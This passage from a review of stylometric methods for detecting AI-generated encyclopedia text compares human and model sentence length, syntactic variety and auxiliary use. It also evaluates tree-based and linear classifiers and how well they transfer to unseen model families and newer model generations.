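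| Writer | Tokens per sentence | Standard deviation across texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 24.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 22.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 | 22.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| Orca | 22.3 | 3.9 |
| Falcon | 22.3 | 3.5 |

Every model's average sentence length is within two tokens of the human average, and Llama 3's is above it. Punctuation accounts for part of GPT-4's gap. Without punctuation, the human average is about 20.8 words and GPT-4's about 19.6. Every model's standard deviation, however, is lower than the human one, by 29% for Orca and 53% for GPT-4.

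By a rough calculation, the difference in spread separates human texts from GPT-4's better than the difference in averages does. The calculation assumes that both sets of averages follow normal curves. A cutoff halfway between the human and GPT-4 averages, at 23.15 tokens, would sort about 60% of the texts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Labeling a text as GPT-4's if its average lies between 18 and 27 tokens would sort about 67% correctly, because 43% of the human texts lie outside that range and only 8% of GPT-4's do.

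The rule is still weak. An average of 32 tokens per sentence is good evidence that a human wrote the text, but an average of 22 is poor evidence that a model did, because most human texts also fall in the middle range.

Two features of the human sample may exaggerate the gap. About 1,500 of the original 2,548 subjects came from a dataset named "20220301.simple", which appears to be a snapshot of Simple English Wikipedia. If so, the human group mixes two editions with different sentence lengths, which would widen its spread. Lists that the software split badly could also have widened it, although Przystalski and colleagues removed 15 outlying texts, mainly because of this problem.

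### Spread within one text

The standard deviations above measure how much the averages differ between texts, not how much sentences vary within a text. A model could alternate sentences of 5 and 39 tokens and still average 22 in every article.

The usual measure of variation within a text is burstiness, a term that linguists also use for words that occur in clusters. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) computes it as the coefficient of variation:

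burstiness = standard deviation of sentence lengths / average sentence length

In the human passage about Hollin Bridge, the sentences have 13, 10, 9 and 14 words. Their average length is 11.5 words and the standard deviation is 2.1, so burstiness, the standard deviation divided by the average, is 0.18. The chatbot's sentences have 21, 22 and 16 words, with an average of 19.7, a standard deviation of 2.6 and a burstiness of 0.13. The chatbot's sentence lengths therefore vary more in absolute terms but less relative to their average. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used, but these passages have far too few sentences to support either conclusion.

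Low burstiness alone also cannot show that a model wrote a text, because burstiness depends on the subject and the writer. An article that describes 30 villages in identical terms will have very even sentences whoever wrote it. Burstiness does not differ between every pair of groups. In the same paper's Reddit data, users whom the researchers classed as likely autistic had almost the same burstiness as other users.

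### Which sentences disappear

Figures for sentences of different lengths show where the variety goes. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues give the number of sentences in each length range, from which these shares follow:

| Sentence length | New York Times journalists | Six base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19% | 16–18% |
| 11–30 | 50% | 63–65% |
| 31–40 | 19% | 13–16% |
| Over 40 | 12% | 4–5% |

The models wrote proportionally almost as many short sentences as the journalists, but fewer than half as many sentences of over 40 words, and more of medium length. The 200-token limit on each model's output may explain some of this difference, since it would cut some long sentences short. News openings are also dense, which probably makes long sentences more common in the journalists' text than in most writing.

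*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that human sentences were 10% to 20% longer than those of 2023 models, but 2025 models write sentences 15% to 30% longer than human ones. The 2025 models also cut sentences of 1 to 15 tokens by factors of 9 to 30, and sentence fragments by a factor of five. A rule that treated a short average sentence length as a sign of AI would have worked on the 2023 texts but not on the 2025 ones.

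Average sentence length changed direction, but in both periods the models wrote too few sentences of some kind. Researchers should therefore compare the full distribution of sentence lengths, or at least the shares of short and long sentences, before relying on an average.

Sentences from newer models are also more regular in structure, despite their length. The computer grammar used in that study successfully analysed about 94% to 95% of human news sentences and nearly 99% of sentences from the newest models. Human writers more often produce constructions that the grammar does not cover or cannot finish analysing.

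### Regenerated Wikipedia articles

Ju and colleagues ran the largest test of spread on encyclopedia text. They gave an instruction-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters the title and first 256 words of each Wikipedia article, asked it to expand them into an article of at least 700 words, and compared the result with the original. After cleaning, they had 114.6 million human sentences and 234 million from Llama 2. They also tested Mistral models and repeated the comparison with news stories and with answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

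Besides length and phrase-based depth, they measured the Yngve score, which is the average number of left branches on the path from the top of the syntax tree to each word. English sentences mostly branch to the right, so a high score indicates an unusual structure, such as the long subject in "That the bridge survived the flood surprised the engineers".

On Wikipedia, the model's sentences varied less than human ones in length, depth and Yngve score. The only exception the researchers found to this pattern was in the Reddit answers, where the spread of depth did not clearly shrink. The model's Wikipedia text also had a smaller share of extreme sentences by length and Yngve score, but about the same share by depth.

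Llama 2's sentences were 1.7 words shorter than those of Wikipedia's editors but had deeper parse trees on average. So a model that writes longer sentences does not necessarily write more complex ones, or vice versa.

The models in the regeneration study did not converge on a middle level of complexity, although Huang and colleagues suggest that models hold complexity at a certain level. Llama's text was mostly more complex than the originals in news and on Wikipedia, where human text is already fairly complex. In the simple Reddit answers, it was mostly as complex as the originals or less so. Ju and colleagues conclude that models produce a more extreme version of the genre.

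The prompts may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' revision prompt named no genre, so GPT-4o-mini may have used its usual style. Ju and colleagues asked for a Wikipedia article, a news article or an "Explain Like I'm Five" reply, which may have encouraged the models to exaggerate the style of each genre. Giving one model the same Simple English article with both kinds of prompt would test this.

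The readability result from Ju and colleagues needs extra caution. Readability depends partly on sentence length, and they calculated it once for each article instead of once for each sentence. Its standard deviation was 2.7 school grades for human Wikipedia articles and 2.1 for Llama 2's, but Llama 2's articles had about twice as many sentences, and an average over more sentences varies less by chance. Sentence length and depth do not have this problem, because the researchers compared individual sentences. The comparison by Przystalski and colleagues largely avoids it too, since the human, GPT and Llama 3 texts all had about ten sentences. The Llama 2, Orca and Falcon texts had only about seven, which should have made their averages vary more, but they still varied less than the human ones.

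### Many human authors and one model

Przystalski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's grammar may also be regular because a single model wrote each set of generated texts, while many people wrote the Wikipedia samples. A set of articles by one careful editor might look just as uniform. Reduced spread would then indicate a single author, not specifically a model.

Zamaraeva and colleagues offer some evidence on this question. They measured the variety of grammatical constructions with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a writer spreads use more evenly over more constructions:

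H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of each construction. With natural logarithms, a writer who uses two constructions equally often has an entropy of 0.69, and one who uses them 90% and 10% of the time has 0.33. The journalists scored 3.342 and the six models between 3.221 and 3.284. The gap is only 2% to 4%, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance, according to a test with 10,000 random reshufflings of the data.

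The combined text of all six models scored 3.265, below the best single model. The models share the same common constructions, so pooling their text adds few new ones. If the models scored lower than humans only because each one was a single author, combining them should have raised the score to the human level. The result counts against that explanation, though not decisively, because four of the six models were versions of LLaMa.

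Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 12 journalists who each had more than 100 sentences in the data. The journalists' grammar differed more from one another's than a typical journalist's did from a model's. A model resembles an average author, so its grammar can be closer to a given journalist's than a colleague's is. Reduced variation in grammar is therefore a marker of AI writing in collections of text, but a single article whose grammar is close to average could easily be by a person.

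Variety in grammar also differs from variety in types of word. Five of the six models scored higher than the journalists for variety in the grammatical classes of words, such as nouns that can take a "that" clause. Anyone claiming that model text is less diverse therefore needs to say what was counted.

Wikipedia would allow a more direct test, because its page histories record who wrote each passage. A researcher could choose editors who wrote many articles almost alone before ChatGPT, measure how much sentence length and depth vary within each editor's work, and compare this with the variation in one model's articles on the same subjects. If the model's sentences were more uniform than those of nearly every editor, the number of authors could not explain the difference.

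## Combining the markers in a classifier

Every marker described so far differs between human and model text on average, but most articles are too short for any one of them to show who wrote the text. Suppose auxiliaries make up 5% of the words in human articles and 4% in a model's articles (both rates are illustrative). An editor wants a cutoff that wrongly flags only 5% of human articles and catches 90% of the model's. If every word were an independent draw, the article would need this many words:

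n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.05 − 0.04)]² ≈ 3,700

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on a normal curve beyond which 5% and 10% of cases lie. A human article of 3,700 words has 185 auxiliaries on average and a model article has 148, so the editor would flag articles with 163 or fewer. At 500 words, the averages are 25 for human articles and 20 for the model's, and a cutoff that flags only 5% of human articles catches only about a quarter of the model's.

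Real articles need to be longer still, because auxiliary use varies with topic and author. If the underlying rate varies between articles with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the required length rises to about 5,700 words. If the standard deviation is above roughly 0.34 points, no length is enough, because a longer article only gives a more precise estimate of its own rate, which may be unusual for a human author.

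Other markers can supply the missing evidence. At 500 words, eight independent markers, each as strong as this one, would reach the editor's target. But if chance variation in the markers has a correlation of 0.5, as it might for overlapping markers such as auxiliaries and passives, even a hundred of them would not reach it. A classifier therefore gains most from markers that measure different writing habits.

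### Decision trees, random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree sorts texts with a series of yes-or-no questions. To choose a question, the training program tries many markers and cutoffs and keeps the split that produces the purest groups. One measure of this is Gini impurity:

G = 1 − p² − q²

Here p and q are the shares of human and model texts in a group. A group of 100 human and 100 model texts has an impurity of 0.5. Suppose the program splits this group by whether a text has more than four participial clauses per 1,000 words, and 80 model texts and 20 human texts do. Each resulting group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The program then looks for the best split within each group.

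Because later tests depend on the results of earlier ones, a decision tree can count a low passive rate as a sign of AI writing in a history article but not in a description of a landscape. It can also pick out a middle range, such as an average sentence length between 18 and 27 tokens, by testing the same marker twice.

A single decision tree tends to learn quirks of its training texts. A random forest trains hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of the texts, with only some of the markers available at each question. The trees then vote, which cancels out many of their individual mistakes.

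*StyleDecipher* (2025), a paper on a detector that uses boosted trees, explains that each new tree corrects the errors left by the previous round. In a simplified example, if the first tree gives an AI-written text a score of 0.6 and the correct score is 1, the second tree is trained to predict the missing 0.4 from the markers. The final score is the sum of all the trees' contributions.

### Wikipedia against six models

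Przystalski and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such classifiers on encyclopedia text. They used the same texts as in their comparison of sentence lengths, 2,424 Wikipedia openings and short descriptions of the same subjects by six models. They gave each model two prompts. One asked it to describe the subject in ten sentences "as plain text", and the other asked for a description "as it would be the Wikipedia page".

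They used two sets of features. The smaller set contains 195 features from StyloMetrix, a free program that measures things such as parts of speech, tenses, modal verbs, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. The larger set contains about 3,000 frequencies of words, part-of-speech tags, short sequences of both, pairs of words linked in the parse tree, and inflections.

The researchers built a simple decision tree from four StyloMetrix features: comparative adjectives, the number of different function words (such as "the" and "but"), vocabulary variety, and fronting (starting a sentence with something other than its subject). They also trained boosted trees, with at most four questions per tree, on each full feature set. They kept all texts about one subject together in either the training or the test group, so the boosted trees could not benefit from having seen the subject before.

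The table shows the accuracy in separating Wikipedia from each model, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Simple tree, plain prompt | Simple tree, Wikipedia prompt | Boosted trees, 195 features | Boosted trees, about 3,000 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.7% | 82.3% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 86.9% | 84.2% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 83.2% | 79.9% | 95% | 99% |
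| Orca | 96.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 100% |
| Falcon | 92.9% | 90.3% | 98% | 100% |

Asking for Wikipedia style made the texts slightly harder to detect. The simple tree's accuracy fell for five of the six models, and by 1.8 points on average across all six. Przystalski and colleagues considered the difference insignificant and ran the boosted trees only on texts from the plain prompt. The 98% for GPT-4 therefore applies to texts from a prompt that didn't mention Wikipedia, but an editor who wants an article would probably ask for Wikipedia style.

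The Wikipedia prompt would probably have little effect on the boosted trees. The simple tree made about a fifth more errors on GPT-4 with this prompt, and if the boosted trees did the same, their accuracy would still be between 97% and 98%. The researchers also ran 100 texts per model and prompt through GPTZero, a commercial detector. It caught 96% of GPT-4's plain texts and 93% of its Wikipedia-style ones, a difference that chance could easily explain in samples this small.

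Another commercial detector, from HIX AI, labeled all 100 human texts correctly. But it also labeled at least 95% of each model's texts as human, so its perfect score on human text is not evidence that it can tell the two apart.

Text length may explain some of the highest scores in the table. Llama 2, Orca and Falcon wrote only about 150 tokens per text, compared with 243 for Wikipedia. Shorter texts usually have a higher type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) because they repeat words such as "the" and "of" fewer times.

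A classifier can reach high accuracy without detecting AI writing. In a side experiment, the researchers shortened the Wikipedia texts with Gensim, an older program that summarizes a text by selecting some of its sentences. A simple tree separated these summaries from Wikipedia with 96% accuracy, although human editors had written the sentences in both. The summaries averaged 71 tokens, compared with 243 for the Wikipedia texts. GPT-4's texts averaged 218, so length probably contributed much less to telling them apart from Wikipedia.

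### Simple English articles in the human sample

More than half of the human sample seems to be Simple English articles, while the models wrote ordinary English. The classifier could therefore have scored well partly by separating Simple English from ordinary English, which would not help an editor of the main edition.

The Simple English texts cannot explain the whole result. The comparison with GPT-4 used 4,878 texts, half of them human, so 98% accuracy means about 100 errors. About 1,000 of the human texts were not from the Simple English dataset. Even if every error had been on those texts, the boosted trees would have classified about nine in ten of them correctly. But including Simple English texts may have affected which features were useful to the classifier. For example, GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite", and a Simple English editor would have reason to avoid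 such words.

The paper gives no date for the other human texts, which the researchers downloaded separately, so some may have been written after ChatGPT's release. Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, criticise the study for ignoring the growing use of AI tools by Wikipedia's contributors. AI-written text among the human samples would normally make the two groups more alike, so it is more likely to have lowered the accuracy than raised it.

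Pawłowski and Walkowiak also object that text by many collaborators has no distinctive authorial style. This is a problem for the literary questions they study, but collaborative prose is the right comparison for judging encyclopedia articles.

### Which features the boosted trees used

Przystalski and colleagues used SHAP to see which features drove the classifier's predictions. SHAP divides the credit for each prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be given to the classifier.

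Suppose a classifier estimates a 50% chance that a model wrote a text before it uses any markers. Adding either the passive rate or the auxiliary rate alone raises the estimate to 60%, and adding both raises it to 65%. Each marker adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7.5 points. Overlapping markers share the credit, so a marker with a low SHAP value may still be useful on its own.

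When the boosted trees had to tell all seven sources apart, these features had the largest effects:

| Feature set | Ten most important features |
|---|---|
| 195 StyloMetrix features | Different function words, words in narrative sentences, variety of vocabulary, a measure of noun phrases, fronting, the difference between the numbers of words and sentences, full stops, all punctuation, commas, numerals |
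| About 3,000 frequencies | Whitespace, nouns, prepositions and similar words, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, determiners, a noun followed by whitespace, "despite", "and" |

Neither list includes auxiliaries or passives. Nouns and proper nouns rank high, partly because the Wikipedia texts contained more names and dates than the models' texts, so the classifier is detecting a difference in content as much as in grammar. A model given the facts along with the title would probably include more names and dates, and these features would help less.

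The difference between Wikipedia and GPT-4 is more clearly grammatical. GPT-4 used sequences of word types at fairly constant rates, while some Wikipedia articles had rates far from the average. Researchers found the same reduced spread in sentence length. Decision trees can use this reduced spread because they can test for both unusually low and unusually high values.

### Sorting seven sources

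In a harder test, Reinhart and colleagues used their random forest to identify which of seven sources, the human author or one of six language models, had written a passage. Each model had continued a passage by the human author, and the instruction-tuned models were told to match its style. The texts ranged from podcasts to academic papers. The forest identified the correct source for 66% of 14,535 test passages, compared with 14% for guessing.

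Most of the classifier's mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. For someone who only wants to separate people from models, the errors that matter are the 9.8% of human passages (about 200 of roughly 2,080) it labeled as model-written and the 4.2% of model passages it labeled as human.

The forest may have made more errors on human passages because it trained on six model passages for every human one, which makes "model" the safer guess in doubtful cases. In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) show how much this ratio matters. They trained forests on texts by 11 models in eight genres, including Wikipedia, with about 34 model texts for every human one. The F1 for human texts was 0.21. This score combines the share of texts labeled human that really are human with the share of human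 texts that the forest finds. It rose to 0.67 when they reduced the training mix to four model texts per human text. The AUC was about 0.98 both times, so the forest ranked the texts equally well, and the F1 rose because the cutoff between human and model texts moved.

In the seven-source version of Przystalski and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the boosted trees with 195 features attributed 10% of the Wikipedia texts to a language model, almost the same share as in Reinhart and colleagues' study. With the larger feature set, the share was 2%. The Wikipedia texts were only about half as long as the texts in Reinhart and colleagues' study, but they all belonged to one genre, and the language models had no human sample to imitate.

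Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human writing from that of one model at a time. Besides random forests, they tried lasso regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and drops those that contribute little. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on their main collection.

| Human text against | Random forest | Lasso regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 96.5% |
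| GPT-4o Mini | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 93.0% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 94.0% | 76.3% |

For chatbots, the weighted sum is only two or three points worse than the forest. An editor who has to explain a result to other editors may prefer it, because each feature's contribution is easy to see. For base models the gap is 17 or 18 points, and Reinhart and colleagues conclude that combinations of features carry much of the signal. Some of the gap could also come from features whose middle range is typical of one group, since lasso regression can only treat a higher rate of a feature as evidence for the same group every time.

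### Grammar, vocabulary and formatting

The random forest classifier that Reinhart and colleagues trained relied mostly on grammar. Its 66 features do not include vocabulary variety, and only a few, such as average word length and lists of hedges, concern words more than sentence structure. Average word length ranked third, behind participial clauses and "that" clauses. Agentless passives ranked 12th and "be" as a main verb 23rd. The features include separate counts for three kinds of modal verb, but no overall auxiliary rate. Grammar can therefore separate chatbot text from human text largely by itself, at least when the classifier has trained on the same models and genres.

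A larger study suggests the opposite. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, trained a linear classifier on 284 features of texts from 30 models and ten sources. They then removed one group of features at a time and retrained it. They scored each version by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and model text.

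| Features used | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All 284 | 83.2% |
| Without 18 part-of-speech features | 82.1% |
| Without 47 parse-tree features | 83.0% |
| Without 58 inflection features | 83.1% |
| Without 3 measures of vocabulary variety | 68.9% |
| Only the 3 measures of vocabulary variety | 78.0% |

Three measures of vocabulary variety did better than the other 281 features together. The small losses in the middle rows understate the value of grammar, because the three grammatical groups overlap. If the part-of-speech features are removed, the parse-tree features still contain much of the same information. A linear classifier also cannot use interactions between features as a decision tree can.

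The importance of vocabulary also depended on the models and the texts. Many of the 30 models were base models, which tend to repeat themselves, and this lowers vocabulary variety. In separate classifiers for each model family, removing the three measures lowered the score by 9.5 points for Google's FLAN-T5 models but slightly raised it for OpenAI's. The OpenAI score was only 55.5% before the removal, so it is weak evidence of which features identify ChatGPT.

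One of the ten sources was SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Removing vocabulary variety from the classifier lowered its score by only 0.2 points on SQuAD, compared with 12.8 points on Reddit answers. The classifier still reached about 80% on the Wikipedia passages, so other features must have compensated. Those features may not have been grammatical, because the full set also covers names, emotional words and meaning.

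Rallapalli and colleagues found that the type-token ratio was the most important of 67 features. Comparing only averages would have missed this, because the models' average was close to the human one. Human ratios were tightly grouped around their average, so both very high and very low values suggested AI writing. Many of the strongest interactions between features also involved the ratio.

Word counts alone can also outperform a classifier that uses grammar. *StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the boosted-tree system from the Wikipedia study that was entered in a detection contest. It used several thousand frequencies of words and grammatical labels, and it wrongly flagged 12.4% of human texts and missed 15.0% of model texts. A simple baseline that used only word frequencies, with less weight on words that occur in many texts, wrongly flagged 10.6%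 and missed 9.3%. The contest covered essays, news and fiction, and some of the model texts were disguised, so the ranking might differ for encyclopedia articles.

The Wikipedia study does not show how much grammar contributed to its 98% result, because its larger feature set mixes words with grammatical labels and the researchers did not test them separately. Training the same boosted trees on words alone, labels alone and both together would show how much grammar adds.

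Formatting is easier to rule out. Whitespace helped identify Llama 2 only because its output contained stray double spaces. Section-heading marks similarly helped the detector that Quaremba and colleagues trained on whole articles. Przystalski and colleagues had already left punctuation out of their larger feature set, and for the two-way comparisons they also removed all 83 features that involved whitespace. The boosted trees still separated Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 98% accuracy.

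## Checking the markers against other models

The boosted trees that separated Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 98% accuracy had been trained on GPT-4's texts. An editor usually does not know which model might have written an article, and companies replace their models often. A marker therefore needs to work on models that the researcher never examined, and few studies can show that it does. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) points out that only 15 of the 44 studies in the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* covered more than one model family, which is a series of related models such as OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama.

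To run the test, a researcher chooses the markers and cutoffs using texts from some model families, then measures the error rate on a family not used in those choices. Holding back one version of a model is a weaker test, because other versions in the training data may share its grammatical patterns. The researcher can hold back a genre in the same way.

### Leaving out a whole family

El Attar and colleagues ran this test on seven families. They first trained and tested a linear classifier on texts from the same family, then trained it on six families and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the macro F1.

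| Family | Trained on the same family | Trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 91% | 72% |
| EleutherAI | 88% | 53% |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 79% | 69% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 77% | 67% |
| BigScience | 66% | 59% |
| GLM (Zhipu AI) | 63% | 56% |
| OpenAI | 56% | 61% |
| Average | 74% | 62% |

The score fell for every family except OpenAI's, which was hard to detect either way. It fell most for the families that were easiest to recognize from their own texts, which means that much of what the classifier had learned about them applied only to them.

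Part of the loss comes from where the cutoff between human and model text falls. The AUC on the left-out families still averaged 0.96, so the classifier usually scored model texts above human ones. Suppose human texts score between 0.1 and 0.4, and the cutoff is 0.5. If a new model's texts score between 0.42 and 0.49, they all rank above the human texts, but the classifier labels them human. Moving the cutoff would fix this, but choosing a new one takes labeled texts from the new model, which an editor checking an article of unknown origin does not have.

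Encyclopedia text was the hardest case. The classifier's F1 score on SQuAD, the source built on Wikipedia passages, was 80% when the training data included both SQuAD and every model family. It dropped to 66% with SQuAD left out, and to 43% on average with the model family left out too. Scientific writing still scored 81% in that last test. The 43% exaggerates the classifier's weakness, because F1 falls when one side of the test has far fewer texts than the other. Across all 70 combinations of family and source, the average F1 was 60%, but the classifier correctly identified 81% of texts, averaged over the human and model sides. SQuAD's short texts, each a single paragraph, may also have lowered its score.

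### Tuning matters more than size

Instruction tuning explains more of the differences between models than size does. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, tuning more than doubled the rate of participial clauses in both sizes of Llama 3. The larger model had only a slightly higher rate than the smaller one, despite having almost nine times as many parameters.

Some differences depend on the model family and have little to do with tuning. GPT-4o joined clauses with "and" less often than people did. Llama did so more often, even in its base versions, so tuning cannot have introduced the pattern. GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while every Llama model used them less often. A classifier trained only on GPT-4o text would treat frequent use of "and" between clauses as a sign of human writing, which would be wrong for Llama.

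Reinhart and colleagues also checked how well their classifiers transferred to other text. Random forests trained on one of their two collections to tell human writing from a single model's were 93% to 98% accurate on the other. Both collections cover a broad mix of genres and include the same six models. Accuracy fell sharply on abstracts of scientific papers that GPT-3.5 had written from the papers' titles. Forests trained on tuned models did better than chance, while those trained on the base versions of Llama scored 50%, no better than guessing. The model, genre and writing task all changed at once in this test, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

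*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* covers more models. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček had 16 models continue passages of contemporary British English and scored the results on Biber's six dimensions. Most models shifted the text toward informational language, explicit reference and non-abstract information. In Biber's scheme, nominalizations raise a text's score for explicit reference, and passives raise its score for abstract information. The shifts therefore agree with the findings of more nominalizations and fewer passives, but each dimension combines several features, so the scores cannot confirm either finding.

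The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing, differing from it about as much as the first half of a human text normally differs from the second. Models from the same company often did not resemble each other, and changing the randomness of the output had little effect.

In the same benchmark, the researchers also compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that simply continues text. The largest shifts on the first two dimensions occurred in fiction, while news and academic texts stayed fairly stable. Tuning may therefore change encyclopedic prose less than it changes stories, although the comparison is imperfect because both versions had some tuning.

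GPT-3.5's style also changed with the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before a user's message. With the long prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. Most researchers reach models through a developer interface, without the chatbot's system prompt, while editors probably paste text from the chatbot itself. A marker measured through the developer interface therefore needs to be checked on text from the chatbot.

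The benchmark also covers Czech, where the shifts were much larger. The most human-like result in Czech, from Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from human writing as the least human-like results in English. Rates from English Wikipedia are therefore a poor guide to other language editions.

### Direction by family

*Like a Human?* (Bagdasarov and Alves, 2025) compared three tuned models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model wrote abstracts for 10,393 computational linguistics papers from their full text, so it had the same facts as the human authors.

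They ranked grammatical categories by their contribution to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a category makes up a share p of human text and q of model text, it contributes:

p × log₂(p / q)

Suppose auxiliaries make up 8% of the words in human abstracts and 6% in a model's. They contribute 0.08 × log₂(0.08 / 0.06), or about 0.033 bits. Passive auxiliaries that fell from 1.5% to 0.75% would contribute only 0.015 bits, although their rate had halved. The ranking gives more weight to common categories, so a rare category can differ substantially without appearing near the top.

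| Feature | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliaries, among word classes typical of people | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Copulas, among grammatical functions typical of people | 3rd | Not in the top five | 3rd |
| Passive auxiliaries, among grammatical functions typical of people | 4th | 5th | Not in the top five |
| Nouns, among word classes typical of the model | 1st | 1st | 1st |
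| Adverbial clauses, among grammatical functions typical of the model | 2nd | Not in the top five | 4th |
| Average depth of parse tree | Lower than human | Higher than human | Lower than human |

All three models use fewer auxiliaries than scientists, but copulas reach the top five only for GPT-4o and Qwen. The agreement on auxiliaries adds to the case that tuning explains the earlier conflicting results, since the LLaMa models that used more auxiliaries than *New York Times* journalists were base models and the Llama 3.1 model here was tuned. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also differ in model versions and genres. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* describes a similar contrast across several registers. ChatGPT relies more on nouns than verbs, while people make more use of tense, aspect and mood, which English expresses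 largely through auxiliaries.

Tree depth is less dependable because it varies by model family. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, measured it in 467,985 texts by people and 11 models. The texts came from eight genres, including Wikipedia, and the averages below pool them all. The model rows are for text generated with ordinary random sampling.

| Writer | Words per sentence | Tree depth |
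|---|---|---|
| People | 23.5 | 6.83 |
| GPT-4 | 19.1 | 6.56 |
| ChatGPT | 20.0 | 6.75 |
| Cohere, base and tuned | 22.1, 21.6 | 6.64, 6.73 |
| Mistral, base and tuned | 21.3, 22.1 | 6.52, 7.02 |
| MPT, base and tuned | 21.0, 22.4 | 6.53, 7.08 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 23.1 | 7.05 |

In all three pairs, the tuned version wrote deeper sentences than the base version. Tuned Llama models wrote deeper sentences than humans here, in the abstracts studied by Bagdasarov and Alves, and in the Wikipedia articles that Llama 2 regenerated for Ju and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote shallower sentences than humans. Depth could help distinguish Llama from GPT, but a researcher who did not know which model to expect could not tell from deep sentences whether a machine wrote the text.

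The output settings can matter more than the model. When base Mistral always chose the most likely next word, its sentences averaged 50.7 words instead of 21.3, and GPT-2's averaged 79.6. Models tend to repeat themselves under this setting. A penalty on repeated words raised tuned MPT's average from 22.4 to 31.7. Zanotto and Aroyehun conclude that human texts have simpler syntax than model texts, but in the table above several models write sentences with shallower trees than people do. Their conclusion fits the older base models under such settings much better than GPT-4.

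Their own classifier, which used ten features including sentence length, tree depth and vocabulary variety, reached only 61% accuracy across the 11 models. The features did not include the rates of auxiliaries, passives or nouns, so the result is little evidence for or against those markers. It does show that sentence length and tree depth are weak markers when the model is unknown.

The spread of these measures was more consistent across models than their averages. In the abstracts, people used a wider range of sentence lengths and tree depths than any of the three models, including Llama, whose averages were on the opposite side of the human average from the other two. Among the 11 models, Zanotto and Aroyehun found that the newer ones had become similar to one another in how much their texts varied, and that their texts varied less than people's.

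### Newer generations

A model's style can depend more on its age than on its maker. Rudnicka and Juzek reused essays on climate change, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation that six models had written in 2024. In 2026 they gave the same prompts to six other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of words that account for most of the variation between texts, on the 150 most frequent words in the health misinformation essays.

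The strongest combination, which accounted for 37.6% of the variation, largely separated the two groups. All six models from the 2024 group fell on one side and five from the 2026 group fell on the other. The exception was Mistral Nemo, which the researchers ran in 2026 but which was released in mid-2024, so the split follows release dates even more closely than it follows the two groups. To check their method, Rudnicka and Juzek reran one of the older models, and it landed close to its original position.

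"Is", "are", "do", "not" and "because" were typical of the newer models, while "and", "can", "information", "individuals" and "significant" were typical of the older ones, which the researchers describe as more formal and more reliant on nominalizations. If newer models also use "is" and "are" more often in encyclopedia articles, the auxiliary gap between models and people has narrowed since the Wikipedia experiment with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The study had no human essays on the same prompts, so it is unclear how far the gap has narrowed, and newer models may still use fewer auxiliaries than people do.

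The nominalization gap was still present in the group of models, up to Claude Haiku 4.5, that Colando and colleagues compared with published experts.

The rate of contractions can change quickly within a single model family. Claude Haiku used 2,550 per million words in the 2024 essays, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612, or about three in every 100 words. Almost every contraction contains an auxiliary or a copula, as in "don't" or "it's". At the newer model's rate, a program that fails to split contractions could miss half of the auxiliaries in a text where they make up an ordinary 6% or so of the words. The models also used eight different characters as apostrophes, so Rudnicka and Juzek had to rewrite their search to find them all. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain contractions, so this problem is more serious for other genres.

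Average sentence length did not change consistently over time. In these essays, newer models tended to write shorter sentences than older ones, but in the news texts of *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, models from 2025 wrote longer sentences than models from 2023. The two results come from different genres and different kinds of prompt.

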